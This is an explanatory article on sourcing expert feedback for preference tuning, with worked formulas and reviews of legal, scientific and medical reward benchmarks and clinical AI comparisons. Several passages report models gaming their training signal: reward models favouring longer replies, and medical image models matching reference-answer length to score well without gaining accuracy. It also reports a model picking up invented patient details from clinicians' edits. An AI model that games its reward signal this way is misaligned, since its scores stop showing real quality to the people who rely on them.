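# Where the expert feedback needed to align AI models in specialized fields comes from

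## What is expert feedback, and where does it enter a model's training?

A language model is a program that predicts how a text will continue. Developers first train it on an enormous body of writing, a stage called pretraining, after which it can plausibly continue almost any document. Nothing in pretraining rewards the model for being useful. If a parent asks a newly pretrained model about a child's fever, it may well produce five more similar questions, because pages on parenting forums tend to continue that way.

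Developers use human feedback to turn such a model into an assistant. People write answers for the model to imitate or judge answers it has produced, and further training shifts the model toward what they wrote or preferred. Expert feedback is human feedback from people qualified in the relevant field, such as a paediatrician for the fever or a tax lawyer for a trust deed. It may consist of judgements, corrections, grading criteria or complete example answers.

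### From pretrained model to assistant

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the procedure OpenAI used to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Much later work builds on this procedure. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance site Upwork and through Scale AI, a data vendor (a company that recruits people and sells their judgements to AI developers). The screening test measured contractors' sensitivity to the preferences of different groups and their ability to spot harmful text, but not their professional qualifications.

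The first of the three steps, supervised fine-tuning, trained the model to imitate example answers, using about 13,000 prompts. In the second step, contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each of some 33,000 prompts. OpenAI split each ranking into pairs (nine answers make 36) and used them to train a reward model, a copy of the language model altered to output a numerical score instead of text. In the third step, the reward model, rather than people, scored the language model's answers to some 31,000 prompts. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model based on such scores, then made high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. A penalty kept the model close to its starting point, because a reward model's scores are reliable only for answers similar to those people ranked. The contractors preferred a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers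 inside a model) to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

During the third step, the reward model scores answers in place of the contractors, so in specialized fields it does not penalize the model for mistakes they could not see, such as a dose that is wrong for a child's weight.

The link between a pair of answers and a score is a formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, sets it out in logistic form. If d is the score of answer A minus the score of answer B, then

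P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

Suppose reply A tells the parent which symptoms need emergency care and scores 2.0, while reply B only reassures the parent and scores 0.5. The difference d is 1.5, e^(−1.5) is about 0.22, and the predicted chance that a judge prefers A is 1/1.22, or 82%. Training tries to reduce the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the judge's actual choice. The loss is 0.20 if the judge picked A and 1.70 if the judge picked B, in which case training pushes the two scores much harder toward the opposite order. Because the formula uses only the difference, scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would also give 82%, and no particular score means that an answer is good enough to send.

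*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed how to express the score using the model's own probabilities, relative to those of the model before tuning. Developers can then train directly on the pairs, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

Both routes are forms of preference tuning, which trains a model to produce the answers that judges prefer when they see two or more. General preference tuning uses everyday requests, judged mostly by people without specialist training. InstructGPT fits that description, but the large laboratories' current models fit it less well because their developers also pay specialists. Demand is high enough that, according to Lambert, buyers of data in mathematical reasoning or coding must reserve a slot weeks ahead.

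### One question, five forms of feedback

Suppose a parent writes to a model that a two-year-old has had a temperature of 39°C since the previous evening, and asks whether to see a doctor. A paediatrician can add her knowledge to the model's training in five ways.

She can write the reply herself. A message this short might take ten minutes, but professional documents can take much longer. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI test made from real work in 44 occupations, puts the average task at seven hours of expert labour. The model then has one text to imitate. That text contains her facts, priorities and tone, but it doesn't show which sentence mattered most or what a dangerous reply would have looked like.

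Or she can read two replies from the model and pick the better one, which takes perhaps two or three minutes. (For GDPval's long work products, each comparison took over an hour.) Telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one, and Lambert gives this as a core reason why comparisons work so well. The training data includes the two replies and her preference, but not her reasons. If she chose the longer reply, the reward model may simply learn to score longer replies higher, a known failing of the method. Her choice is also only relative, so even if both replies are wrong, the data will still mark one as better.

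A rubric puts the reasons on record. It is a list of checkable criteria, often weighted, for grading the answers to one particular question. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used four weights: 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. An invented rubric for the fever question might have one of each:

- names the signs that call for emergency care (essential)
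- asks how the child is drinking and behaving (important)
- suggests ways to keep the child comfortable (optional)
- avoids giving a dose without knowing the child's weight (pitfall)

Writing a list this short might take the paediatrician 15 minutes. A reply that meets every criterion except the second earns 2.2 of a possible 2.9 points, a score of 0.76. An LLM judge, a language model that grades or compares answers, can check each new reply against the criteria without her, so one rubric can score any number of replies, whereas a comparison covers only one pair. Gunjal and colleagues had their model write 16 answers to each question, and a small OpenAI model scored them all.

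Writing a usable rubric is hard, even for experts. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026) asked 20 clinicians to write rubrics for 823 medical encounters. For each case, the clinician read the transcript and the patient's history, compared three to five AI-written notes, marked the best and the worst, and then wrote the criteria. An LLM judge scored both notes three times, and the rubric counted as valid only if the best note's lowest score was higher than the worst note's highest. Of the 5,797 rubrics created, 3,060 passed. Recognizing the better note and writing criteria that an LLM judge will apply as intended seem to be separate skills. Rubrics also vary widely in length. The clinicians' rubrics had a median of five criteria, while those in *LexRubric* (2026), a test of open-ended legal tasks, average 19. Each lawyer who worked on *LexRubric*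 earned between $44.1 and $73.5 per item for the rubric and a reference answer.

The form in which expertise arrives can matter as much as the expertise. Gunjal and colleagues trained one small model in several ways on about 3,500 medical prompts and tested the results on 1,000 others, all from HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with grading criteria by physicians. Imitating expert answers gave a score of 20.4%. Reinforcement learning against rubrics by people gave 34.8%. Some of that gap is an artefact, since the test grades by the same kind of rubric that the second model trained on, and reinforcement learning differs from imitation in more than the feedback it uses. (Gunjal and colleagues also work for Scale AI, which sells expert data.)

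In their other comparison, which is harder to explain away, rubrics that a language model wrote while looking at a reference answer did as well as the human ones, at 35.9%. Without the reference answer, the score fell to 32.0%. Such rubrics are a kind of AI feedback, meaning judgements or criteria that a model produces in place of a person. The experts' knowledge still seems to have reached training through the reference answers. That would also fit a result in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of the field. On a test named RubricBench, replacing model-written criteria with expert ones raised the accuracy of LLM judges by about 27%.

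The fourth form is a checked final answer. The parent's fever question has no single right answer, but a question about the volume of one dose does, if the parent gives the child's weight and the strength of the syrup. The paediatrician works out or confirms the volume once, which may take a minute or two here and far longer for a hard problem. A program then compares each of the model's attempts with that answer and scores it 1 or 0. This is a verifiable reward, a score that comes from a program, a solver or an answer key instead of a person's judgement. Gunjal and colleagues point out that it is the simplest possible rubric, with one criterion of weight one. It is easy to apply and hard to dispute, but a model can reach the right number by bad reasoning and still receive the full reward.

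Finally, she may correct a draft in the course of her ordinary work. For example, her clinic may use a model to draft replies to parents, which she fixes before they go out. This takes no time beyond the job itself. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways to use such edits in training. The corrected text can serve as an example for the model to imitate, the corrected and original texts form a preference pair, and the model can be trained to reduce the amount of editing needed. These three signals have different weaknesses. If an editor in a hurry stops at a text that is better than the draft but still poor, the preference pair is valid but the text is a bad example to imitate.

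Medical corrections can also contain facts the model had no way of knowing. The paediatrician may add a line about the child's seizure last winter, which she remembers but the model never saw. If developers train on that reply as it stands, they teach the model to make up medical histories. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) examined 30,000 encounters from a product that drafts doctors' notes, and estimated that over 45% of the edited notes contained at least one addition unsupported by what the model had seen. Real edits like these are not public, so they built a partly artificial set from hospital records for their training experiment. Training on the raw edits made the model's summaries more like those of clinicians but also increased the unsupported content. When they first removed the unsupported edits and those that reflected only personal preference, the model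 kept much of the gain and stayed largely faithful to its sources. Developers therefore need to sort the corrections they collect from ordinary use before training on them, even though the corrections are free to collect.

### Agreement rate and kappa

Two paediatricians may judge the same reply differently. The simplest measure of this is the agreement rate, the share of cases on which two raters give the same judgement. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and the professionals who graded GDPval did so 71% of the time. LLM judges agree with people at similar rates. GDPval's automated grader agreed with the professionals in 66% of cases. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) found that its LLM judge agreed with people 62 to 80% of the time on questions about engineering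 and cooking, while people agreed with each other 69 to 77% of the time.

Such percentages overstate how well raters agree when one verdict is much more common than the other. Suppose two paediatricians each mark the same 100 replies as pass or fail, each passes 90, and they agree on 80. These figures are possible only if both passed the same 80 replies and each passed the ten that the other failed, so they never agreed that a reply was unsafe.

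Kappa corrects for this. It is

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

so that 0 is what chance would give and 1 is perfect. Two raters who each pass 90% of replies at random will both pass 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of them and both fail 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, which makes 82% agreement by luck alone. For the two doctors kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about −0.11, slightly worse than chance. Had each of them passed only half of the replies, chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same 80% would have meant a kappa of 0.60. Choices between two answers suffer less from the problem, because raters seldom have a strong leaning toward whichever comes first. If the InstructGPT contractors had no such leaning, their 72.6% corresponds to a kappa of about 0.45.

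Neither number measures whether the raters are right. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human judgements are noisy but have little systematic bias, while model judgements have little noise but more bias. An LLM judge can therefore agree with itself perfectly while repeating the same mistake.

### Facts, standards and taste

The paediatrician has several kinds of knowledge about the fever, and we would expect two good doctors to agree on some kinds more than others. Some of it is fact, such as the right dose of medicine for a given weight. If two doctors disagree about that, at least one is wrong, and they can usually settle it by checking a reference book. The same book may have been in the model's pretraining data.

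Some of a doctor's feedback reflects the standards of her profession, such as when to send a family to hospital in the middle of the night and how many unnecessary visits are acceptable to catch one serious infection early. Competent doctors can disagree on these questions without any of them being wrong. Shah and colleagues attribute disagreements over the same encounter to specialty norms, risk tolerance and ideas about documentation. Averaging does not help much with such disagreements, because the midpoint between two doctors' thresholds for sending a patient to hospital is a threshold that neither of them uses.

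The rest is practical taste, such as opening with what the parent should do now and stopping after six sentences. Jeong and colleagues filter out much of this before training because they treat it as personal preference about bullet points, abbreviations and the order of problems. They also note that preference can be hard to tell from medical judgment. An edit that changes "probable" to "possible" might be a habit of style, or it might reflect how sure a careful doctor should be.

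### Two hypotheses

One view is that a model for specialized work mostly does not need its own supply of feedback, because judgement is largely shared. A good answer about a fever, like a good answer about a leaking roof, deals with the question asked, invents nothing and admits doubt where there is doubt. On this view, the model already has the specialized knowledge from pretraining, and general tuning only has to bring it out. Ouyang and colleagues saw signs of this. InstructGPT could answer questions about computer code and sometimes followed instructions in other languages, though both were rare in its tuning data. Their reward models also predicted the choices of contractors whose judgements were not in the training data with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for contractors whose judgements were. But the new contractors were of the same general kind, so this second result shows that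 one group of laypeople can stand in for another and leaves open whether laypeople can stand in for paediatricians.

The rival view is that each field needs its own labels and that these are scarce. An outsider may be unable to tell a safe reply from an unsafe one, and the standard that separates them may never have been written down, in which case a model could not have learned it from pretraining or general tuning. Karouzos and colleagues start from earlier findings that preference tuning loses some of its benefit outside the material it was done on. Gunjal and colleagues found that a fixed list of generic criteria, such as being concise and correct, made a worse training signal than criteria written for the particular question. A language model wrote the specific criteria, so this finding supports the need for specific feedback more than the need for scarce experts. Lambert observes that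 the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, even though a person's judgement costs a dollar or more and a model's costs less than a cent. The laboratories still pay for human data, though they may be mistaken about its advantage.

If judgement is shared across fields, expert labels should only slightly improve a well-tuned general model, and labels from one field should help in another. If it is not, a model with only general tuning should stop improving before it reaches professional standard, and a modest number of labels from the right field should noticeably improve it. The answer could also depend on the kind of expertise, since facts might carry over easily while thresholds for acceptable risk might hardly carry over at all.

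This is difficult to test on the best-known models because their "general" tuning already includes the work of paid specialists. Such a model may do well on a medical question because judgement transfers or because doctors helped train it. Karouzos and colleagues avoided this problem by starting with two open models that had only been pretrained, so they knew which preferences were used to train them.

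## Does preference tuning on one kind of material carry over to another?

Domain shift is the difference between the material developers tuned a model on and the material people use it on. To measure its effect, Karouzos and colleagues tuned two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B (8 and 7 billion parameters), on human preferences about one kind of material (the source). They then tested the models on another kind (the target), for which they used no human preferences. They did this with three source-target pairs, none of which came from a licensed profession.

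The first pair goes from summaries of Reddit posts, with about 92,000 human comparisons, to summaries of news articles. The second goes from questions on an engineering forum to questions on a cooking forum. The third goes from requests for help with cybercrime to requests for help with violence, and its labels mark which of two answers is safer.

The study compared five methods. Direct preference optimization (DPO) and ORPO both learn from pairs of answers, but ORPO simultaneously trains the model to imitate the preferred answer. KTO needs only single answers marked good or bad. PPO and GRPO are forms of reinforcement learning that use a reward model to score answers. In GRPO, the model writes several answers to each prompt, and training favours those that score above the group's average.

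The judge was GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model. It compared the tuned model's text with one written by a person and picked the better, and the win rate is the share of cases in which it picked the model's. For the dangerous requests, the score was the share of answers that OpenAI's moderation filter did not flag. Karouzos and colleagues checked the judge against people only on the forum questions, using 60 items per forum and volunteers who needed no knowledge of engineering or cooking. The judge agreed with the volunteers about as well as another volunteer would have, but agreement among the volunteers was itself low, with an average kappa of 0.25 for engineering and 0.30 for cooking. So the win rates are a loose measure of what laypeople find helpful, and they are little evidence of whether an engineer would approve the answer.

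### Summaries, cooking and refusals

These are the win rates of Llama-3.1-8B on summaries, in percent:

| Training | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 44.97 | 15.96 |
| Imitating Reddit summaries | 59.57 | 36.07 |
| Imitation, then DPO on Reddit preferences | 89.87 | 58.09 |
| Imitation, then GRPO on Reddit preferences | 62.57 | 58.78 |
| Imitation, then PPO on Reddit preferences | 44.30 | 59.69 |
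| Imitation and DPO on model-written Reddit labels | 90.52 | 62.88 |
| Imitation and DPO on model-written news labels | 95.79 | 78.50 |

The DPO step raised the model's win rate by 30 points on Reddit posts, the material it was tuned on, and by 22 points on news, so roughly three quarters of the improvement carried over. Karouzos and colleagues stress that DPO's final win rate was 32 points lower on news than on Reddit, and conclude that the method over-specializes. But the gap was 29 points before any tuning, so comparing what each step added seems more informative. GRPO's gap is under 4 points because it did worse than DPO on Reddit and no better on news. All three methods ended between 58% and 60% on news, so the gap would matter little to a newspaper choosing among them.

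The gap also depends on the model. OLMo-3-7B started with a gap of under 3 points, and DPO on Reddit material alone left it at about 1. When OLMo was first trained to imitate both Reddit and news summaries, DPO on the same preferences brought it to 87.78% on Reddit and 66.90% on news. The gap was much larger, at about 21 points, but the model was also much better at summarizing news.

On the forum questions, gaps stayed within about 8 points whatever the method, and Karouzos and colleagues infer that signals of general helpfulness transfer readily. The scores before tuning make this less impressive. Llama won 61.37% of its comparisons on cooking questions straight after pretraining and 61.45% after imitation and DPO on engineering material, so the engineers' preferences neither helped nor hurt its performance.

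Tuning on engineering answers also changed the model's style in a way the judge missed. One cook asked why people put vegetables under a roasting turkey. The model tuned on engineering answers explained that they soak up fat that might otherwise smoke or start a fire, while the untuned model said they flavour the gravy. When Karouzos and colleagues told the judge to penalize answers in the wrong style for a cooking forum, the engineering-tuned model's win rate fell to 57.62%.

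Tuning OLMo with KTO on the cybercrime preferences raised the share of its answers that passed the filter from 35.94% to 74.52% for cybercrime requests and from 48.22% to 76.49% for requests about violence. Tuning Llama using GRPO and a reward model trained on the cybercrime preferences raised the share only from 38.40% to 43.90% for cybercrime and from 32.90% to 39.50% for violence. Karouzos and colleagues conclude from results like Llama's that refusal of cybercrime does not transfer to violence, but the training had hardly taught Llama to refuse cybercrime, so there was little to transfer. One likely reason the training had so little effect is that the safer of two answers may still be harmful.

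Form and style transfer worse than helpfulness because they depend more on the kind of text. DPO doesn't use the judges' reasons, so it makes the model more likely to produce whatever sets the preferred answers apart in that particular collection. Some of those features, such as dealing with the question, are useful nearly everywhere, while others suit only certain material. For example, a chatty summary suits a Reddit post but looks odd above a news story, and the model can't learn that difference from the Reddit data.

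If that is right, the model mainly needs to see the conventions of the target material, and examples should be enough to show them. The results are consistent with this. Adding news summaries to the imitation stage, with no preferences about them, raised Llama's win rate on news from 36.07% to 57.31%. The win rate was 65.56% when the model imitated news summaries first and Reddit summaries second, followed by DPO on the Reddit preferences.

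### Labels from a larger model

The biggest gains on news came from AI feedback. A larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, wrote up to three answers to each target prompt, and each answer was treated as preferred over the original human text. DPO on these pairs gave a win rate of 78.50% on news, while imitating the larger model's answers alone gave 83.37%. Training with a tenth of the labels worked just as well, at 83.68%.

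This result might only reflect how well the larger model writes. To check, Karouzos and colleagues had that model label the Reddit posts instead. Training on those labels improved the result on news by about 5 points over DPO on the human Reddit preferences. Using model-written labels for news rather than Reddit added almost 16 more points, so most of the benefit came from training on news.

Model-written labels also changed the results for refusals. The larger model was told to decline dangerous requests firmly and offer a safe alternative. Training on the larger model's answers to prompts about violence brought Llama above 95% on violence with every method except PPO, and above 99% on cybercrime, which those labels did not cover. Narrow refusal training seems able to carry over if the examples actually contain refusals.

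But training on model-written labels made the summaries less varied. Karouzos and colleagues drew 16 summaries of each of 500 articles and measured how much the 16 differed in meaning. On a scale where 0 means identical, the score was 0.46 after imitation of Reddit summaries and 0.07 or 0.08 after imitation, DPO, KTO or ORPO on model-written labels. Summaries of articles about food fads, a Greek island and football refereeing all began with "The article discusses", followed by what the author argues or recommends. The judge did not penalize this sameness. In a separate check it had rated the larger model's news summaries above the human ones 96.5% of the time, so a small model that copies the larger one's manner will score well whether or not newspaper readers would like the result.

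### Into law and medicine

Few studies directly test transfer into professional fields, and their labels tend to come from software. In *RLearner-LLM*, Bao, Denny and colleagues (2026) tuned three models to explain the answers to multiple-choice questions from university courses in biology, law and medicine. They first trained the models to imitate explanations written by undergraduates, then applied DPO using pairs of explanations that two other models had ranked. One estimated whether an explanation logically implies the correct answer, giving an entailment score between 0 and 1, and the other rated the explanation's general quality.

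According to the paper, the law and medicine courses supplied no questions for the preference pairs. On that basis the entailment scores, before and after DPO, were:

| Course | LLaMA-2-13B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 0.27 → 0.32 | 0.32 → 0.23 |
| Medicine, year 1 | 0.09 → 0.43 | 0.25 → 0.21 |
| Medicine, year 2 | 0.23 → 0.39 | 0.16 → 0.20 |

A third model, Gemma 4, improved on all three courses, but this is not evidence of transfer because its preference pairs came from a pool covering every course, as an appendix shows. The other two models improved in four of six cases.

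Even those four provide little evidence about professional judgement. No lawyer or doctor labelled anything, each test had only 100 questions, and the model that scored the final explanations had also helped rank the training pairs. The results depend on the measure too. Qwen3's entailment score in law fell, but its explanations covered 81% of the correct option's text, up from 52%.

Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026), in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, wanted a model that can tell whether the passages supplied with a legal question support an answer, and that prefers an admission of ignorance when the passages don't contain the answer. Their test uses 100 expert-written questions on the criminal law of Victoria, Australia. Tuning on general preference pairs for the same behaviour, with no legal material, improved the legal judgements of both models they report.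 Models tuned mainly on Victorian criminal law also did better on American legal tasks, including a gain of 16.2 points on questions about housing statutes.

Victorian criminal law doesn't help with American tenants' legal questions, so what carried over was presumably the tendency to check an answer against its source. LLM judges supplied the labels here too, and the Victorian test has only 156 pairs, so a score near 60% has a margin of error of roughly eight points either way.

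### General reward models on experts' judgements

Another way to look for transfer is to check how often existing models agree with experts. Each test item is a pair of answers, one of them agreed to be better, and guessing picks that one 50% of the time.

*LegalRewardBench* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,331 pairs of answers, mostly on Chinese law. (Franzone and colleagues gave a different test the same name.) Annotators with legal knowledge wrote rubrics from reference answers, a program or a model scored the candidate answers, and a person checked each pair. The best LLM judge, Claude Opus 4.7, chose correctly 86.85% of the time. Dedicated reward models, most of them trained on general preferences, scored between 63% and 78%.

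In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked scientists who had recently posted preprints to rate hypotheses that language models had proposed from the puzzles in those preprints. More than 5,000 scientists gave usable ratings of novelty, feasibility and probability of being true. The top three reward models on a general benchmark matched the scientists' preferences 47% to 55% of the time, which is about the rate expected by chance. A 14-billion-parameter model trained on the scientists' ratings reached 62% to 69%. For comparison, independent conference reviewers agreed on which of two submissions was better 61% of the time, though that is a different task.

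The medical test, *Med-RewardBench* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), is older, and the models it covered are now well out of date. Three general practitioners compared answers to questions about 1,026 medical images. OpenAI's o1, the best of 32 models, agreed with them 68.86% of the time. Its agreement ranged from 76% in gastroenterology to 59% for ear, nose and throat, with 68% in ophthalmology, 66% in radiology and 62% in general surgery. Models built for medicine scored 51% to 58%. Because the doctors were generalists, an eye specialist might have disagreed with them about the eye scans.

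The best scores, in percent, were:

| Test | General LLM judge | Dedicated reward model | Model trained for the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese legal tasks, Huang and colleagues | 87 | 78 | 79 |
| Scientific hypotheses, Bao and colleagues | 61 | 55 | 69 |
| Medical images, Ding and colleagues | 69 | not tested | 58 |

Comparing rows is risky because some tests have harder pairs than others. The legal set excludes contested cases, keeping only pairs where the scores clearly differed and the person and the automatic scorer agreed. Specialists also helped train the models in the left-hand column, so that column does not isolate lay preferences.

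The same reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, scored 78% on the legal pairs and between 49% and 55% on the scientific ones. I would attribute the gap to the fact that every legal question had a reference answer, while nobody knew which scientific hypotheses were true, rather than to law being closer to everyday life than biology.

### Facts, then standards, then taste

The legal results suggest that when an expert contributes a fact, it is better to give it to the model as text than to train the model on it. Qwen3-8B's accuracy as a judge rose from 75.69% to 82.26% when Huang and colleagues showed it a reference answer. Training the model on 39,000 legal pairs raised its accuracy to 78.96% with one method and lowered it to 72.95% with another. For Claude Opus 4.7, a reference answer helped most in tasks such as predicting sentences and outcomes (87.50% to 96.11%) and much less in judging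 legal drafting (82.66% to 85.48%). Two other models became worse at judging drafts when given a reference answer. A reference answer establishes what the law says, but two drafts that both get the law right can still differ in quality.

Professional standards seem to divide into general habits and specific thresholds. The habits carry over quite far. In *MedPRMBench*, Zheng, Wang and Wu (2026) trained a model to check medical reasoning one step at a time, using errors that 86 physicians had reviewed. Without further training, it beat six of nine mathematics-trained checkers on each of two existing benchmarks for step-by-step checking. On medical questions, the physicians' review raised the share of errors caught by 6.55 percentage points and cut false alarms on sound reasoning from 5.6% to 2.1%.

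None of these experiments tests a threshold such as when to send a feverish child to hospital at night. Agreement with doctors' overall preferences may not be a good substitute for such a test. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) calls pairwise preference "a poor proxy for clinical safety" in its subtitle.

Preference tuning easily teaches a model the style of preferred answers, which is easy to mistake for knowledge of the subject. Because expert comparisons are expensive, developers of medical image models often use an existing reference answer as the preferred one and the model's own answer as the rejected one. *Analyzing and Improving Fine-grained Preference Optimization in Medical LVLMs* (2026) reports that the reference answers tend to be shorter, and that the model learned to match their length and to score well on the preference task without becoming more accurate about the images.

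The scientists' ratings are the best evidence here that some taste has to come from experts, since general reward models could not predict them. That taste also seems partly shared across fields. In the survey by Bao and colleagues, one model trained on all the fields together did nearly as well as separate models for each, although nobody reports training a model on biologists' ratings alone and testing it on social scientists' ratings. Changing the question mattered more than changing the field, as models trained only on novelty ratings correctly predicted feasibility ratings 41% to 49% of the time, slightly worse than guessing.

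## In medicine, do general models or specialized tools give doctors better answers?

Doctors can ask clinical questions of a general model such as GPT, Gemini or Claude, or of a tool built for medicine. If a specialized field needs its own expert feedback, we would expect the medical tools to give better answers. Two studies compared them in June 2026 and reached opposite conclusions.

The best-known tool is OpenEvidence, which searches the medical literature and has a language model write an answer with citations from what it finds, a design called retrieval-augmented generation. The company estimates that 40% of American physicians use it, according to *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026), a news report in a medical journal. A rival, UpToDate Expert AI, comes from the publisher of a reference work that many hospitals subscribe to.

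### HealthBench and its physician baselines

Both studies took questions from HealthBench, which also supplied the medical prompts for Gunjal and colleagues' rubric experiment. OpenAI released HealthBench in May 2025 with 5,000 health conversations, most of them written by language models, and recruited 262 physicians from 60 countries to write the grading criteria. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which presents a Chinese alternative, reports that HealthBench has 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation. Some criteria carry negative points, as *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains. The LLM judge that applied the criteria was originally GPT-4.1.

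HealthBench scores depend heavily on which part of the test a model takes. In a chart from OpenAI, its o3 model scored 59.8% on the full set and 31.6% on HealthBench Hard, 1,000 conversations chosen for their difficulty. It scored 92.8% on HealthBench Consensus, which uses only criteria that at least two physicians had validated. The older GPT-4o scored 32.0% on the full set and zero on HealthBench Hard. The survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) notes that average scores doubled within a year, but worst-case performance was still about a third lower than the average.

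OpenAI also had physicians write answers for HealthBench. Those who worked without AI scored below the models. Others tried to improve a model's answers, and succeeded with models from September 2024 but not with models from April 2025. These results don't show that the newer models knew more medicine than the doctors, because a rubric with 11 criteria rewards an answer that covers a lot of ground, and few doctors write that way to a patient. They do suggest that having experts correct model answers had stopped adding much to scores on HealthBench. The criteria themselves still came from physicians, who do not always agree on them.

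### The NYU Langone study

Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) made the first of the two comparisons in *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*. Most of the team works at NYU Langone Health, a hospital system in New York. They tested two clinical tools, OpenEvidence and UpToDate, and three general models on 500 questions from MedQA, a set of medical licensing exam questions, and 500 from HealthBench. GPT-5 came first on both, scoring 96.2% on the exam questions, compared with 89.6% for OpenEvidence and 88.4% for UpToDate. GPT-4.1 graded all the answers, and no doctor read them.

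*Nature Medicine* later published the reviewers' objections and the team's replies in a *Peer Review File*. One reviewer pointed out that OpenAI had made the winning model, the model that graded the answers, and HealthBench itself. The general models might also have seen both public tests during training. In response, the team tested newer general models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) and replaced the single grader with a majority vote among the three. They also added a third test, built from 100 queries that clinicians had typed into NYU Langone's secure GPT service.

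Twelve physicians scored the answers to these queries without knowing which system had written them. Three of them rated each answer from 1 to 4 on correctness, completeness, safety and clarity. The general models won again when the revised study appeared on 12 June 2026. The HealthBench figures below come from EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*:

| System | HealthBench (%) | Doctors' queries (1 to 4) |
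|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 88.0 | 3.54 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.0 | 3.52 |
| OpenEvidence | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 61.3 | 3.17 |

Google's AI Overview, the free summary that appears above search results, scored 3.27 on the doctors' queries, about the same as the two clinical tools.

The physicians' ratings are the strongest part of this study, and the reviewer who had raised the objections asked the team to treat these ratings as the main evidence. All 12 physicians gave the general models higher scores overall than the clinical tools. They agreed much less about individual answers, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.10 to 0.20. This measure works like kappa but allows for more than two raters and counts near misses as partial agreement. The physicians could still agree overall because each scored about 150 answers, enough for much of the noise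 in individual scores to average out.

OpenEvidence did worst on clarity, at 2.84, and the team concluded that its weakness was communication rather than knowledge, which seems only partly right. If the overall score is a plain average of the four ratings, OpenEvidence averaged about 3.37 on the other three, still below the general models' overall scores. The physicians could also leave notes on answers they had marked down, which the team sorted by type of complaint. OpenEvidence accounted for 13 of the 18 complaints about disorganized answers and 12 of the 33 about missing safety information, but only four of the 20 about factual errors. These counts are rough because the notes were optional. The systems did not differ significantly in how often the physicians flagged harmful content or invented facts.

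Some of the disorganization may have come from how the team collected the answers. They typed questions into the clinical tools' websites by hand, but queried the general models through an API, which lets one program send requests to another. Copying an answer from a website can damage its formatting or cut it short.

The clinical tools' answers to the exam questions may also have been older than the general models'. OpenEvidence and UpToDate have identical MedQA scores in the 2025 preprint and the published study, which suggests that the team reused the tools' answers from autumn 2025. The team queried the new general models in February 2026.

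### The study of OpenEvidence's own queries

*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) uses Real-POCQi, a collection of 620 questions from 30 specialties that American physicians had put to OpenEvidence between 7 and 14 June. A model reworded each question slightly to protect privacy. A typical question is how soon after delivery to repeat a blood sugar test in a woman with prediabetes.

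In the study, 149 physicians made 1,156 comparisons of answers from OpenEvidence, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. Each physician saw questions from their own specialty, with two unlabelled answers side by side, and judged which was better, or whether they were equal, on each of five dimensions. In the main analysis, they saw only the text of the answers, without citations.

The results are margins, meaning the percentage of comparisons a system won minus the percentage it lost. GPT-5.5, for example, won 14.7% of its accuracy comparisons with OpenEvidence and lost 45.0%, a margin of about −30 points. The other 40% were ties. Averaged over all opponents, the margins were:

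| System | Accuracy | Clinical utility | Source quality | Verifiability | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | +24.7 | +29.6 | +38.8 | +26.2 | +30.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.1 | +3.5 | −2.7 | +0.5 | +3.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −1.5 | −13.7 | −14.1 | −8.6 | −3.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | −21.1 | −19.4 | −22.1 | −18.0 | −30.2 |

Many of the accuracy wins were slight. When Feng and colleagues counted only answers that a physician called "much better", OpenEvidence's accuracy margin fell to 9.6 points. Length explains some of GPT-5.5's poor showing. Its answer was shorter in 83% of its comparisons, and when its answer was longer, its accuracy margin was close to zero. OpenEvidence stayed 17 points ahead on accuracy even when its answer was shorter, so length doesn't explain its lead.

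It is less clear what the physicians were judging. Half of the comparisons took them 127 seconds or less, which is enough time to read two answers and form an impression on five dimensions, but hardly enough to check a dose or look up a trial. OpenEvidence had its largest lead on source quality, although the physicians in the main analysis could not see any citations. They could judge sources only by the guidelines and studies named in the text, or by how authoritative the answer sounded. OpenEvidence's citations seem to be real. Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026) checked 4,979 of them in *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties* and confirmed none as fabricated, though they did not test whether the references supported the claims.

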